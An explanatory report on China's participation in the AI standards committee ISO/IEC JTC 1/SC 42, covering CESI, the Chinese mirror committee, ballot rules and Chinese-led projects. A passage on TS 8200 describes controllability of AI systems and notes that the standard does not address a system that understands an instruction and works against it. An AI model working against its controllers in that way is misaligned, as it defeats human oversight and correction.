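# CESI and China's role in the international AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

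## What CESI does and how the Chinese mirror committee works

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence. Its members are countries, and each prepares its votes, comments and proposals at home in a "mirror committee". The secretariat of China's mirror committee is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a public institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CESI's staff therefore organise the preparation of Chinese positions on AI standards. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the government agency that is China's member in the international bodies, holds the country's vote, not CESI.

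### How SC 42 works

SC 42 has two parent organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each with one member per country. Computing falls between their fields, so they share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which splits its work among subcommittees. According to JTC 1, it created SC 42, the subcommittee for AI, at a plenary in Vladivostok in October 2017 and appointed Wael William Diab of the United States as chair. ISO lists his current term as ending at the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, whose staff circulate documents, run ballots and record resolutions. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

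Only countries vote in SC 42, so companies such as Huawei and Microsoft have no seat of their own. A country that joins as a P-member (for "participating") is obliged to vote and has one vote, equal to any other. Some outside organisations, including the European Commission and the OECD, have liaison status, which lets them follow and contribute to the work without a vote.

Working groups write the text of a standard. SC 42 has five, which cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. It also shares joint groups with other committees. National bodies nominate the experts who sit in the working groups. Under Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the common rulebook, these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country.

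The two most important jobs at this level are convenor and project editor. The convenor chairs a working group, plans its meetings and judges when its members have reached consensus. The project editor maintains the draft of a single document and incorporates countries' comments. Neither job carries an extra vote, but both give the holder a chance to influence the wording. The committee can support an editor's nomination by resolution. In Seoul in April 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to register a preliminary project on auditing AI management systems, support the nomination of Yonosuke Harada of Japan as its editor, and ask the committee manager to call for experts.

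SC 42 publishes three main kinds of document. An International Standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, needs the widest agreement and can set requirements that an organisation must meet before it claims conformity. A Technical Specification (TS) can also set requirements but needs less consensus, and committees tend to choose it where the technology is still developing. A Technical Report (TR) only provides information, like ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI. Counts of "international standards" often include all three, so they need checking. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract cites them.

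### From SAMR down to the Chinese AI subcommittee

In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the regulator responsible for standards policy. SAC became part of SAMR in a 2018 government reorganisation but still uses its own name when dealing with ISO and IEC. MIIT is the ministry responsible for the industry, and CESI is its institute. They all meet in SAC/TC28 (TC28), the national committee for information technology standards.

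TC28 dates from 1983. It mirrors all of JTC 1 except subcommittees SC 27 and SC 32, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project funded by the European Commission, the EFTA secretariat and Europe's standards organisations to follow Chinese standards work.) In July 2025 TC28 had 20 subcommittees, 24 working groups, 4 research groups and more than 2,000 member organisations.

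TC28's leadership shows how closely the agencies are tied. The committee began its fifth term in May 2026 with 114 members, after SAMR approved the renewal, and CESI kept the secretariat. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026) lists Xiong Jijun, an MIIT vice minister, as chair; Liu Hongsheng, an SAC director-general, as vice chair; and Liu Xiangang, a CESI vice president, as secretary-general.

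CESI also houses the secretariat of SAC/TC 260, the cybersecurity committee that mirrors SC 27, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). This explains one of the two gaps in TC28's coverage. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) credits the institute with leading work on the national AI standards system, the overall plan for which standards China needs. CESI maintains a platform for testing whether AI software and hardware work together, and has announced pilot assessments of companies against a national standard on AI risk management. Because it helps plan the standards, runs the committees and checks companies against the results, CESI probably has more influence than the word "secretariat" suggests.

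SAC/TC28/SC42, here called the Chinese AI subcommittee, is the part of TC28 that mirrors SC 42. Its number copies the international one, and SESEC's reports often shorten its name to "SC42", so readers have to check which committee is meant. The subcommittee was formed in March 2020 and first met in Beijing on 6 August 2020, with more than 70 experts attending in person and another 300 online. According to Wu (2020), reporting for SESEC, it started with a general working group and four research groups, on models and algorithms, chips and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness. Its plan for the first year included administrative tasks, such as creating an e-mail account for public comments, a logo and a procedure for recruiting members. The plan also called for converting Chinese national standards into international ones faster.

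SC 42 was by then more than two years old. SAC had been China's member throughout that time and held its vote, as it does today. TC28 itself probably handled the preparation, with CESI as its secretariat, because TC28 was the counterpart of all of JTC 1. This is inferred from TC28's remit, but it is consistent with the subcommittee later growing out of TC28. The new subcommittee gave AI a dedicated committee without changing China's membership of SC 42.

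### The mirror work, step by step

SAC's national rules for taking part in ISO and IEC work apply well beyond AI. About 870 ISO and IEC committees have a Chinese mirror, according to SESEC's *China in International Standardization*. The paperwork of other mirror committees is therefore a fair guide to what the AI subcommittee has to do.

The process starts with registering experts. SAC has an application form for people who want to join an ISO or IEC working group, and SAC/TC 265, the mirror committee for superconductivity, posts it on its website with the other forms. Registration affects access as well as status, because SC 42's working documents are behind a login and a company without a registered expert depends on the mirror secretariat to see a draft.

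The secretariat then circulates each draft to members and collects their comments. SAC/TC 265 provides comment forms in Chinese and English. Presumably specialists write in Chinese and the secretariat sends ISO an English version. There are separate forms for replying to a draft under review and for the mirror committee's reports to SAC on its work.

The secretariat must then turn the comments into one national position: approve, disapprove or abstain, along with any changes China wants. This step is the hardest to follow from outside, because an SC 42 ballot result shows how China voted and what it asked for, but not which company wanted which change or whose views were rejected.

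The last step is sending a delegation to the meeting. *关于组织参加 ISO/TC 201 第 35 次全体会议的通知* (2026), a notice from SAC/TC 608, the mirror committee for surface chemical analysis, sets out the rules for a plenary in Canada in November 2026. The secretariat vets applicants, assembles the Chinese delegation and submits it to SAC for approval. Organisations may not contact ISO on their own, and nobody may represent China without approval. Delegates draw up a plan before the meeting and keep to the agreed position while there. The head of delegation votes on resolutions and states China's position, and other delegates need the head's authorisation to do so.

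SAC holds China's vote and approves the delegates, the head of delegation casts the vote at the meeting, and CESI and the subcommittee prepare China's position. Agreed national positions are ordinary in ISO. American delegates get theirs from the U.S. Technical Advisory Groups, which have their own chapter in ANSI's *Guide for U.S. Delegates to ISO and IEC Meetings*. But ANSI is a private non-profit, while in China a state agency approves the delegates. The rule is also in slight tension with the principle that working group experts speak for themselves. The two don't formally conflict, because delegates represent their countries at a plenary, but someone who drafts in a working group and joins the delegation later that week is unlikely to change position in between.

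For anyone who wants to ask a mirror committee directly, ANSI (2019) reported that SAC had released a list of contacts.

### Members, working groups and companies

SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) gives the fullest count of the Chinese AI subcommittee, from its July 2025 plenary: 62 expert members, 602 enterprise members and 27 working groups, plus 106 experts registered in SC 42. The subcommittee added 23 of those experts in 2024, when it also set up 12 new working groups, ten of them for industrial applications.

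In a second account of the same week, SESEC writes that "all 17 working groups" reported to the plenary. That is ten fewer than in its first account, and ten is also the number of new industrial groups, which may not have had anything to report yet.

In December 2025 the subcommittee still had "over 100" registered experts, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), and planned more groups for industries such as petrochemicals and cars. For 2026 SESEC has published a new membership figure for TC28, the 114 above, but none for the subcommittee. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) covers the first session of a new working group on embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines). The subcommittee had its own group on that subject in 2025, but the new one reports directly to TC28, the subcommittee's parent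 committee.

The subcommittee's Fundamental (International) Working Group is responsible for international work. Its tasks include bringing SC 42 standards into the Chinese system, preparing proposals for SC 42, and following the work of other standards bodies. Technical working groups also take part in some projects. The Trustworthy AI Working Group has taken on getting a China-led SC 42 specification on generative AI risks published, and the Chip and System Working Group lists an SC 42 report on machine learning hardware among its results. When tracing a Chinese proposal, it helps to look for the technical group as well as the international one.

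Companies supply much of the expertise, though they have no vote in SC 42. CESI held a symposium on international AI standards in April 2026 with Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, iFlytek, SenseTime, ZTE and others, and officials from MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce also attended. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), Huawei briefed the participants on progress in SC 42.

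Officially, foreign companies can also take part. SAC's *外商投资企业参与我国标准化工作的指导意见* (2017), a set of guiding opinions on foreign-invested enterprises, promises them the same treatment as domestic firms. Their representatives may join national committees, subcommittees and working groups as members or observers, help draft national standards, and take part in ISO activities under the usual national rules. The guidance covers joint ventures and wholly foreign-owned companies but not the Chinese branches of overseas firms, and it requires representatives to speak and write good Chinese.

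Although the rules treat foreign companies equally, few appear to participate. CESI's 2021 white paper lists Microsoft's and IBM's Chinese companies among its dozens of contributors. But according to SESEC, Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of the subcommittee's national standards for large AI models. The sources do not show whether the cause is language, lack of interest or some informal barrier.

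### The General Group and the MIIT committee

Two other Chinese bodies have names that are easily confused with the subcommittee's. SAC set up one of them, the National AI Standardization General Group, in 2018 as a coordinator. It plans the national system of AI standards, decides which committee should handle which technical content, and links basic standards to those for particular industries. It has an expert advisory group and held its own plenary in July 2025, just before the subcommittee's. Many of the same people are involved in both bodies, though. CESI's president, Yang Xudong, presented the General Group's report at that plenary, and the two bodies jointly keep the list of standards that make up the national framework. The General Group is still not a mirror committee, and the fact that it has existed since 2018 does not mean that it represented China in SC 42 before 2020.

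The second body, the AI Standardization Technical Committee (MIIT/TC1), is newer and belongs to MIIT alone. The ministry announced it in December 2024, and Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* dates its first meeting to 27 December. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025) reported that it was the ministry's first committee of this kind. It writes sector standards, which apply within an industry and rank below national ones. Some of its 41 founding members came from companies that are also active around the subcommittee. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) names people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

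After a year, MIIT/TC1 had grown to more than 800 member organisations and 8 working groups, while the subcommittee had 602 enterprise members in July 2025. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* raises the possibility that the two will compete. This seems plausible within China, since both work on large models and embodied intelligence, but the subcommittee remains China's mirror committee for SC 42. At least one MIIT/TC1 sector standard, on testing embodied intelligence, has become the basis of a project at the International Telecommunication Union, whose drafts and votes will not appear in SC 42's records.

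## How a Chinese proposal becomes an SC 42 standard

China needs other countries' support both to start an SC 42 project and to publish the result. It can choose the topic, write the first outline and nominate an editor, but it is only one of the 49 P-members counted in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

ISO and IEC now share a single edition of Part 1 of the Directives, which ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026. It replaces the supplement that JTC 1 committees used to follow. The thresholds below come from the new edition, but the two projects described later began under the older rules, which had some different deadlines and job titles.

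### From an idea to a ballot

A proposal can start in any of the Chinese AI subcommittee's working groups. According to SESEC, MIIT's 2024 guidelines set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, which gives the groups a reason to look for topics. At this stage the Chinese members decide everything, including the scope and who writes the draft.

Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal has to come from a national body, a committee or its secretariat, a liaison organisation of the highest category, or the management of ISO or IEC. A company therefore cannot take its idea to a ballot alone, and a Chinese company normally goes through SAC.

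In SC 42, the idea usually goes to one of the international working groups first. Working groups had recommended all six NP ballots that the committee requested at its October 2024 plenary in Versailles. Chinese experts can present their case in the working group, but experts from other countries can ask them to narrow the scope, wait, or add the material to an existing project.

If an idea needs more study, SC 42 can register a preliminary work item, which has no target dates. Two Indian-edited projects took this route in 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show that in April the committee registered preliminary items on removing personal identifiers from training data and on the reliability of AI systems. Six months later, the committee asked for NP ballots on both. Under the new rules, a preliminary item lapses if it does not become a formal proposal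 within 24 months.

The formal proposal consists of a form, which SC 42 calls Form 4, and a first draft or at least an outline. The proposer justifies the project, nominates someone to lead it and suggests a working group. China probably has the most influence over the content at this stage, because the other countries start from its outline. The committee's chair and secretariat check the form and can add comments and recommendations. Since October 2026, proposers must also use the form to explain any departure from the committee's business plan, although ISO (2026) told committees that a departure does not prevent approval.

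SC 42 then passes a plenary resolution asking the committee manager to open the ballot, and often supporting a named editor. The resolution can pass even if some countries record objections or abstentions. Passing it doesn't approve the project, because the Directives require countries to decide on new proposals by correspondence. Technical Reports are an exception because SC 42 can register one by resolution, without an NP ballot. It did so in Versailles for a report on data profiles with a Korean editor, despite an objection from France.

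To pass the NP ballot, a proposal needs approval from at least two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those that approve must commit experts to the work (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members). Abstentions do not count. A negative vote counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good.

These rules make it hard for one or two countries to block a project. If 20 of the 49 P-members abstain, 20 of the other 29 can approve it, and ten can stop it. If only the United Kingdom and the United States vote against, five votes in favour are enough, provided that all five countries supply experts. China would presumably be one of the five, so it needs four partners. For a specialised topic, finding those experts may be harder than winning the vote. If a proposal wins the vote but has too few experts, it can go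 to an additional four-week ballot to find more.

### Drafting and the final vote

Once the project exists, the committee appoints a leader, taking the proposer's nominee into account. In 2024 SC 42 called this person the project editor. Under the new Directives, a project leader manages the work and an optional project editor maintains the text. If there is no editor, the leader does both jobs. Comparing old and new records therefore means checking for either title.

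Both must set aside their national position, and the editor has to follow the working group's instructions. A Chinese editor can still influence how an agreed change is worded, but cannot keep a passage that the group has decided to remove. Countries that voted against the project can also send experts to the working group to try to reshape the text.

When the working draft is ready, it normally becomes a committee draft. Countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. If the secretariat wants to move on but two or more P-members disagree, the draft has to be discussed at a meeting. The chair judges whether there is consensus, which means that no important part of the interests concerned maintains sustained opposition on substantial issues. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. If it is unclear whether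 there is consensus, the chair can treat a two-thirds majority as sufficient.

The formal votes are as follows.

| Vote | Used for | Normal length | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP ballot | International Standard or TS | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from five that approve |
| Enquiry draft (DIS) | International Standard | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
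| Final draft (FDIS) | International Standard | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |
| Draft Technical Specification (DTS) | TS | 8 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members voting |

All national bodies, not only SC 42's P-members, can vote on an enquiry draft or a final draft. Abstentions again do not count, and a negative vote needs supporting technical comments. The limit on negative votes makes a full standard easier to block than a Technical Specification. If 40 P-members and no other bodies vote, 11 negative votes will block a standard, but blocking a specification takes 14. A specification can also skip the committee draft. A proposer who expects opposition therefore has a good reason to ask for a specification, and a committee can fall back on one if a full standard fails.

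The enquiry draft stage is the last real opportunity to change an International Standard. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise, countries vote on a final draft that the committee can no longer change technically. After approval, the project leader does a final check of the text, and ISO's central office has six weeks to publish it.

Under the new rules, ISO also cancels a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Opponents can therefore stop a project without winning a vote if disagreements in the working group last long enough.

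### ISO/IEC 25623 and the objections in Versailles

ISO/IEC 25623 is an example of a proposal that got through the first half of this procedure despite objections. The planned International Standard, *Artificial intelligence — Machine learning (ML) model description framework*, covers a general framework for describing machine learning models and the elements of documentation that help people manage and use a model throughout its life. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses such models.

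Working Group 2, which deals with data, recommended the proposal to the Versailles plenary. In Resolution 351, SC 42 requested a twelve-week NP ballot and supported Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. Ma had worked as an editor on the committee's report on computational approaches since 2019. The United Kingdom and the United States objected. Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden abstained.

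ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records objections to four of the other five proposals for an NP ballot at the same meeting. The objections to the Chinese project are therefore weaker evidence of Western resistance than they seem on their own. The table covers all six requests for an NP ballot.

| Proposal | Proposed editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
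|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning model description | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| De-identification of training data | India | United States | 1 |
| Reliability assessment | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |

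The objections do not appear to have been aimed at China. The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four of the six proposals, only one of which was Chinese, and an Indian proposal drew the most objections. The United Kingdom also objected to extra time for two existing projects with German and Canadian editors.

The resolutions don't include reasons, but workload is a plausible one. SC 42's business plan listed balancing new work with existing projects as a challenge for 2024, and the committee set up a group on best practice for new proposals. By September 2025, SC 42 had 61 active projects.

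There are two reasons for caution. The Chinese proposal attracted the most abstentions, and some countries might have abstained because they were uncomfortable with it but preferred not to object. Every proposed editor in the table also came from Asia, so the Versailles meeting cannot show whether the British and Americans would have been as critical of a European proposal.

At the April 2024 plenary in Seoul, a German-edited proposal on uncertainty in AI systems passed without objection, and so did a standard on measuring AI performance co-edited by Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States. But the United States objected to a second NP ballot on a Korean-edited specification for lightweight AI systems. The American co-editor may have helped the Chinese-edited project, although one case is not enough to tell.

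The NP ballot on ISO/IEC 25623 opened on 20 November 2024. It passed, and SC 42 registered the project on 29 April 2025. The public entries don't give the vote count or show how the two objectors and the seven abstaining countries voted. The Indian-edited proposal on generative AI output, which had faced four objections, also appears among the new areas of work in the 2025 business plan. So objections at a plenary are a poor guide to whether a project will go ahead.

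ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Machine learning (ML) model description framework* was last recorded at stage 20.00, the code for a new project in the work programme, and SESEC still listed it as an approved work item in December 2025. At this stage, a project has a number and a working group but no committee draft. Countries have not voted on its content, so it is still a Chinese-led project rather than a Chinese-led standard. If the 36-month limit runs from registration, the project has until April 2028 to reach the approval stage, unless it gets an extension.

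### ISO/IEC TS 8200 and the control of AI systems

ISO/IEC TS 8200 completed the process from proposal to publication. At its online plenary between 26 April and 7 May 2021, SC 42 agreed to launch the NP ballot, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The specification came out almost three years later, on 10 April 2024. Its editor was Xiaoqi Cao of China, whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2024. SESEC lists it among the standards whose development Chinese experts led.

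ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property of an automated AI system that allows an outside "controller" to intervene in it. The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, possibly a machine. It acts through control points, the parts of the system's interface that accept intervention, such as a physical switch or a software function.

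A system has to meet two conditions. It must show the controller its state, through observable internal parameters or behaviour, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that it moves from one state to another. Meeting only one is not enough. For example, an operator with a working stop button still needs to be able to tell when to press it.

In a transfer of control, one party releases a set of control points and another takes them over. If a remote operator takes over a delivery robot that has been driving itself under a program's supervision, the transfer is complete when the operator holds the controls, even if the operator has not yet braked or steered. The specification treats the handover separately from any action that follows because the handover itself takes time and energy, can interrupt the system's work, and may leave either side uncertain about what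 is happening.

Designers therefore have to think about the system's states in advance. The specification recommends states that are meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, and can be observed by qualified people, for example through logs. Each state should also have a defined way to enter it. The specification divides states into safe and unsafe, and counts uncertain states as unsafe. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. Possible causes include a lost connection, a shortage of resources and a security problem.

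Later clauses set general requirements for controllability, with separate ones for systems that continue to learn, and define levels of controllability. Other sections cover design and testing whether the controls work. Two annexes give examples of how to document the test results. The document applies to companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations throughout a system's life.

The specification does not decide who should be in charge. It calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, but the controller can be a machine, so a system could meet the two conditions with no human supervising it. SC 42 is dealing with human oversight in a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105, which extends TS 8200 and has a Japanese editor. TS 8200 also does not use "control" in the common risk-management sense of an organisation's measures for limiting risk.

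Its model also suits robots and industrial controllers better than general-purpose language models. Engineers can list the main states of a robot or controller fairly easily, but this is harder for a language model because its behaviour varies with every request. The document's open-ended list of causes of loss of control consists mostly of technical failures. It does not mention a system that understands an instruction and works against it, a central concern in AI safety research.

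None of this content is distinctively Chinese. The specification takes its definition of controllability from SC 42's own terminology standard and many other terms from existing engineering standards. Canada has also adopted the specification, according to *Information technology*, the entry for it from the Canadian standards organisation CSA. China's influence is easier to see in the choice of topic and the editor's post than in any particular requirement, at least without the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

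### The 2018 proposals that disappeared

SESEC's December 2025 list has six published documents and five in development under Chinese leadership. The list doesn't include failed proposals, so it shows what China has achieved but not how often its proposals succeed.

At its second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, SC 42 received three proposals on big data. Two were from China, on big data interfaces, and one was from India, on the management of data analytics. The committee sent all three to Working Group 2 for further discussion.

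SC 42 agreed to an NP ballot on the Indian proposal in April 2019 and approved the project plan that October, with Gautam Banerjee of India as editor. The proposal became ISO/IEC 24668, a standard on managing big data analytics, and IEC announced its publication in November 2022.

There is no similar record for the Chinese proposals. The committee's plenary highlights, which are detailed up to April 2023, mention no NP ballot or project on big data interfaces. SESEC's list of Chinese-led work doesn't include such a project either. The working group may have rejected the idea, China may have withdrawn it, or some of the material may have gone into another project. In April 2020, SC 42 widened the group's scope from big data to all data related to AI, which may have made a separate standard on interfaces less attractive.

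Whatever the reason, the proposals appear to have stopped before any country had to vote against them. To find cases like this, a reader has to follow each proposal forward from the early plenary records, because working backward from the published standards will miss them.

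## Which offices, projects and meetings China has had in SC 42

China has never chaired SC 42 or run its secretariat. Its main position is convenor of Working Group 5, which covers computational approaches to AI. Chinese experts have convened that group since it was created. SESEC's December 2025 list shows Chinese experts leading 11 of the committee's documents. SC 42 has met in China only once, for its first plenary in 2018.

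### From a study group to Working Group 5

At that first plenary, in Beijing, SC 42 set up one working group and three study groups. Each study group was to look into a subject and suggest projects. According to *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), a presentation by the Luxembourg standards body ILNAS, Tangli Liu of China became convenor of the study group on computational approaches, with Qun Zhang, also from China, as secretary. The group was to examine techniques such as machine learning and automated reasoning, and how developers build specialised systems such as those for computer vision.

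Six months later SC 42 turned the other two study groups, which had Irish and Japanese convenors, into working groups, but only renewed Liu's as a study group. Liu's group did not become Working Group 5 until April 2019. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) lists Liu as the working group's first convenor and Ning Sun, also of China, as its secretary. In April 2022 the committee confirmed a new convenor and thanked the previous one "for her service". The new convenor was presumably Sun, who is listed as convenor in the officer lists of November 2024 and September 2025.

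The lists give each officer's national body, which for China is always SAC, but not where Liu or Sun worked, so they are not evidence that CESI or a particular company holds the post. A person's name doesn't reliably show which country they represent either. For example, Wei Wei, the longtime editor of the committee's terminology standard, is listed under Germany.

The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists 11 convenors as of September 2025, for five working groups and six joint groups. Ireland supplies three and Japan two, while China, France, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States supply one each. China's convenor leads a working group. Chinese experts have also held smaller posts. Qun Zhang was once secretary of Working Group 4, and in April 2024 SC 42 made Wanzhong Ma its liaison to SC 35, the JTC 1 subcommittee for user interfaces.

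### Does China also convene Working Group 2?

SC 42's own lists name David Boyd of the United States as convenor of Working Group 2, on data, in both November 2024 and September 2025. His predecessor, Wo Chang, was also American. According to SESEC's December 2025 report, however, Chinese experts convene Working Group 2 as well as Working Group 5. The committee's lists are better evidence of who convened Working Group 2 in that period, because SESEC was reporting on a meeting of the Chinese subcommittee.

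SESEC could still have been right by December, because a new convenor could have taken over at SC 42's plenary in Sydney. Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC JTC1/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of that meeting as 20 to 24 October 2025. In Versailles in 2024, the committee appointed convenors for Working Groups 1, 3 and 4 for 2025 to 2027, but not for Working Group 2, so Boyd's term was on a different cycle. SC 42 thanked Working Group 2's "past and interim convenors" in April 2023. If Boyd started around then and also had a three-year term, the term would have been due for renewal in late 2025 or early 2026.

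China has one confirmed convenor and a second reported only by SESEC. The Sydney resolutions are the place to check the second appointment.

SESEC also says a Chinese expert is secretary of Working Group 5. Sun held that post before becoming convenor, but the 2024 and 2025 lists show no secretary for the group. SC 42 also named no one from China when it thanked its secretaries in Versailles.

### The eleven documents credited to China

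SESEC lists the 11 documents by number and title but doesn't name their editors. The editors' names in the table come from SC 42's plenary records for 2019, 2020 and 2024.

| Document | Status in December 2025 | Type | Subject | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24372 | Published 2021 | Technical Report | Overview of computational approaches | Wanzhong Ma |
| TS 4213 | Published 2022 | Technical Specification | Performance of machine learning classifiers | Not named |
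| 5259-4 | Published 2024 | International Standard | Process framework for data quality | Not named |
| 5392 | Published 2024 | International Standard | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | Ruiqi Li |
| TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Technical Specification | Controllability of AI systems | Xiaoqi Cao |
| TR 17903 | Published 2024 | Technical Report | Overview of machine learning computing devices | Not named |
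| 4213 | In progress | International Standard | Performance measurement for four kinds of AI task | Lingzhong Meng, with Michael Thieme (United States) |
| 25623 | In progress | International Standard | Description of machine learning models | Wanzhong Ma |
| 25872-1 | In progress | International Standard | Knowledge enhancement for pretrained models | Not named |
| TS 25568 | In progress | Technical Specification | Risks in generative AI | Not named |
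| TS 42112 | In progress | Technical Specification | Efficiency of model training | Not named |

Five of the 11 are full standards, four are specifications and two are reports. SESEC calls the published ones "6 international standards", but only two of them are International Standards in the strict sense.

The number 4213 appears twice in the list, which therefore covers ten subjects rather than 11. The published specification deals with classification, where a system sorts items into categories. The new project adds regression, clustering and recommendation, and would produce a full standard. It also has an American co-editor, so "led by China" can mean shared leadership.

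SC 42's records confirm a Chinese editor for five of the documents. Only SESEC and Chinese officials attribute the other six to China. Fan Kefeng, a CESI vice president, described 5259-4 as a Chinese-led standard at a press conference in November 2026 (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). Fan had also presented the Chinese subcommittee's work at the meeting SESEC reported on, so his account and SESEC's are probably not independent.

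At least five of the documents belong to Working Group 5: TR 24372, 5392 and the projects on performance measurement, training efficiency and knowledge enhancement. The last three are among the five existing projects in the group's plan for the year from September 2025. China may have wanted the convenor's post because its experts already had proposals in this field, so these figures don't show that the convenor steered work to Chinese editors.

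Most of the committee's widest-ranging standards have had non-Chinese editors. German editors worked on AI terminology, risk management, impact assessment and the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. Most of the Chinese-led documents are more specialised, although some have a broad purpose. In April 2024 SC 42 approved requests to classify 13 documents as "horizontal", meaning that committees in many fields can build on them. Three of these were on SESEC's list: 5259-4, 5392 and TR 17903.

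### China's share of the work

In September 2025 SC 42 had 40 published documents and 61 active projects. On SESEC's list, China has 6 published documents and 5 active projects, which are 15% and 8% of those totals, or 11% of the two combined. The Chinese subcommittee's 106 registered experts were at most 13% of SC 42's "800+" experts.

SESEC's list dates from December 2025, the committee's totals from September and the count of Chinese experts from July. Anything SC 42 published between September and December would reduce the 15% slightly. Even so, an equal split among the 49 P-members would give each about 2%, so China is clearly one of the larger contributors.

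China's share of published documents has fallen, though. SC 42 published eight documents in the year to September 2025, none of them on SESEC's list. Their editors came from Germany and Korea (two each), Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year earlier, China's six documents made up 19% of the 32 published by then.

China's share of new projects may be higher. The business plan describes four of the five Chinese-led projects in progress as new areas of work or extensions of existing ones. If all four are among the 17 projects that SC 42 added that year, China leads almost a quarter of them.

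SC 42's lists of reappointed editors provide a way to compare China with other countries without relying on SESEC. The table counts appointments, so a person who edits two documents counts twice.

| Country | October 2019 | October 2020 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Korea | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 0 | 2 |
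| China | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All countries | 13 | 11 | 27 |

By this measure, China's share was between 7% and 9% each time. In 2024 it had half as many appointments as Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom. Both of its appointments in SC 42's 2024 list were for documents the committee had already published.

The lists leave out people nominated for new projects, such as Ma for the model description standard, and some editors of older documents, so they probably understate China's role. SESEC's list, however, may overstate it because it lists shared work as China's alone. A reasonable estimate of China's share is roughly a tenth of SC 42's documents.

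### SAMR's figure of 78

A much larger number, 78, appeared in November 2026. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that Sun Wei, a deputy department head at SAMR, told a press conference that China had led 29 general AI standards and coordinated work on another 49 for particular sectors. Neither Xinhua nor 付, who covered the same event for *Science and Technology Daily*, lists the 78 standards, so readers cannot check them individually from these reports. There are also several reasons not to read the figure as a count for SC 42.

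The total covers ISO and IEC as a whole. SAMR said that 15 Chinese technical bodies were involved in the 49 sector standards, and gave examples from smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water management. They include the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which means using data to predict when industrial equipment will fail, and a general guideline on managing smart water systems. SC 42 works with committees in other fields, but most of these standards probably belong to the committees for those industries.

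In 付's Chinese account, China "led" (牵头) the 29 general standards but "coordinated and promoted" (统筹推动) the 49 for particular sectors. The headline and opening sentence of Xinhua's English report say that China led all 78, though the report makes the same distinction further down.

Even the 29 cannot all be SC 42 documents that China leads in SESEC's sense, because they outnumber SESEC's December 2025 list by 18. To close that gap in 11 months, China would have had to lead more new projects than the 17 that SC 42 added from all countries in the year to September 2025. Some of the 29 must come from other committees, or SAMR must be using a looser definition of leadership. One of the areas SAMR named was human-computer interaction, which is close to the work of SC 35.

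SAMR also said at the press conference that it was having 78 of China's national AI standards translated into 12 languages. These are separate from the 78 international standards.

### The Beijing plenary in 2018

The Beijing plenary ran from 18 to 20 April 2018. According to ILNAS, 87 delegates from 17 countries attended and passed 13 resolutions. They also chose the first convenors, who came from Canada, China, Ireland and Japan. They assigned Working Group 1 the terminology standard, with a German editor, and a framework for machine learning systems, with a British editor.

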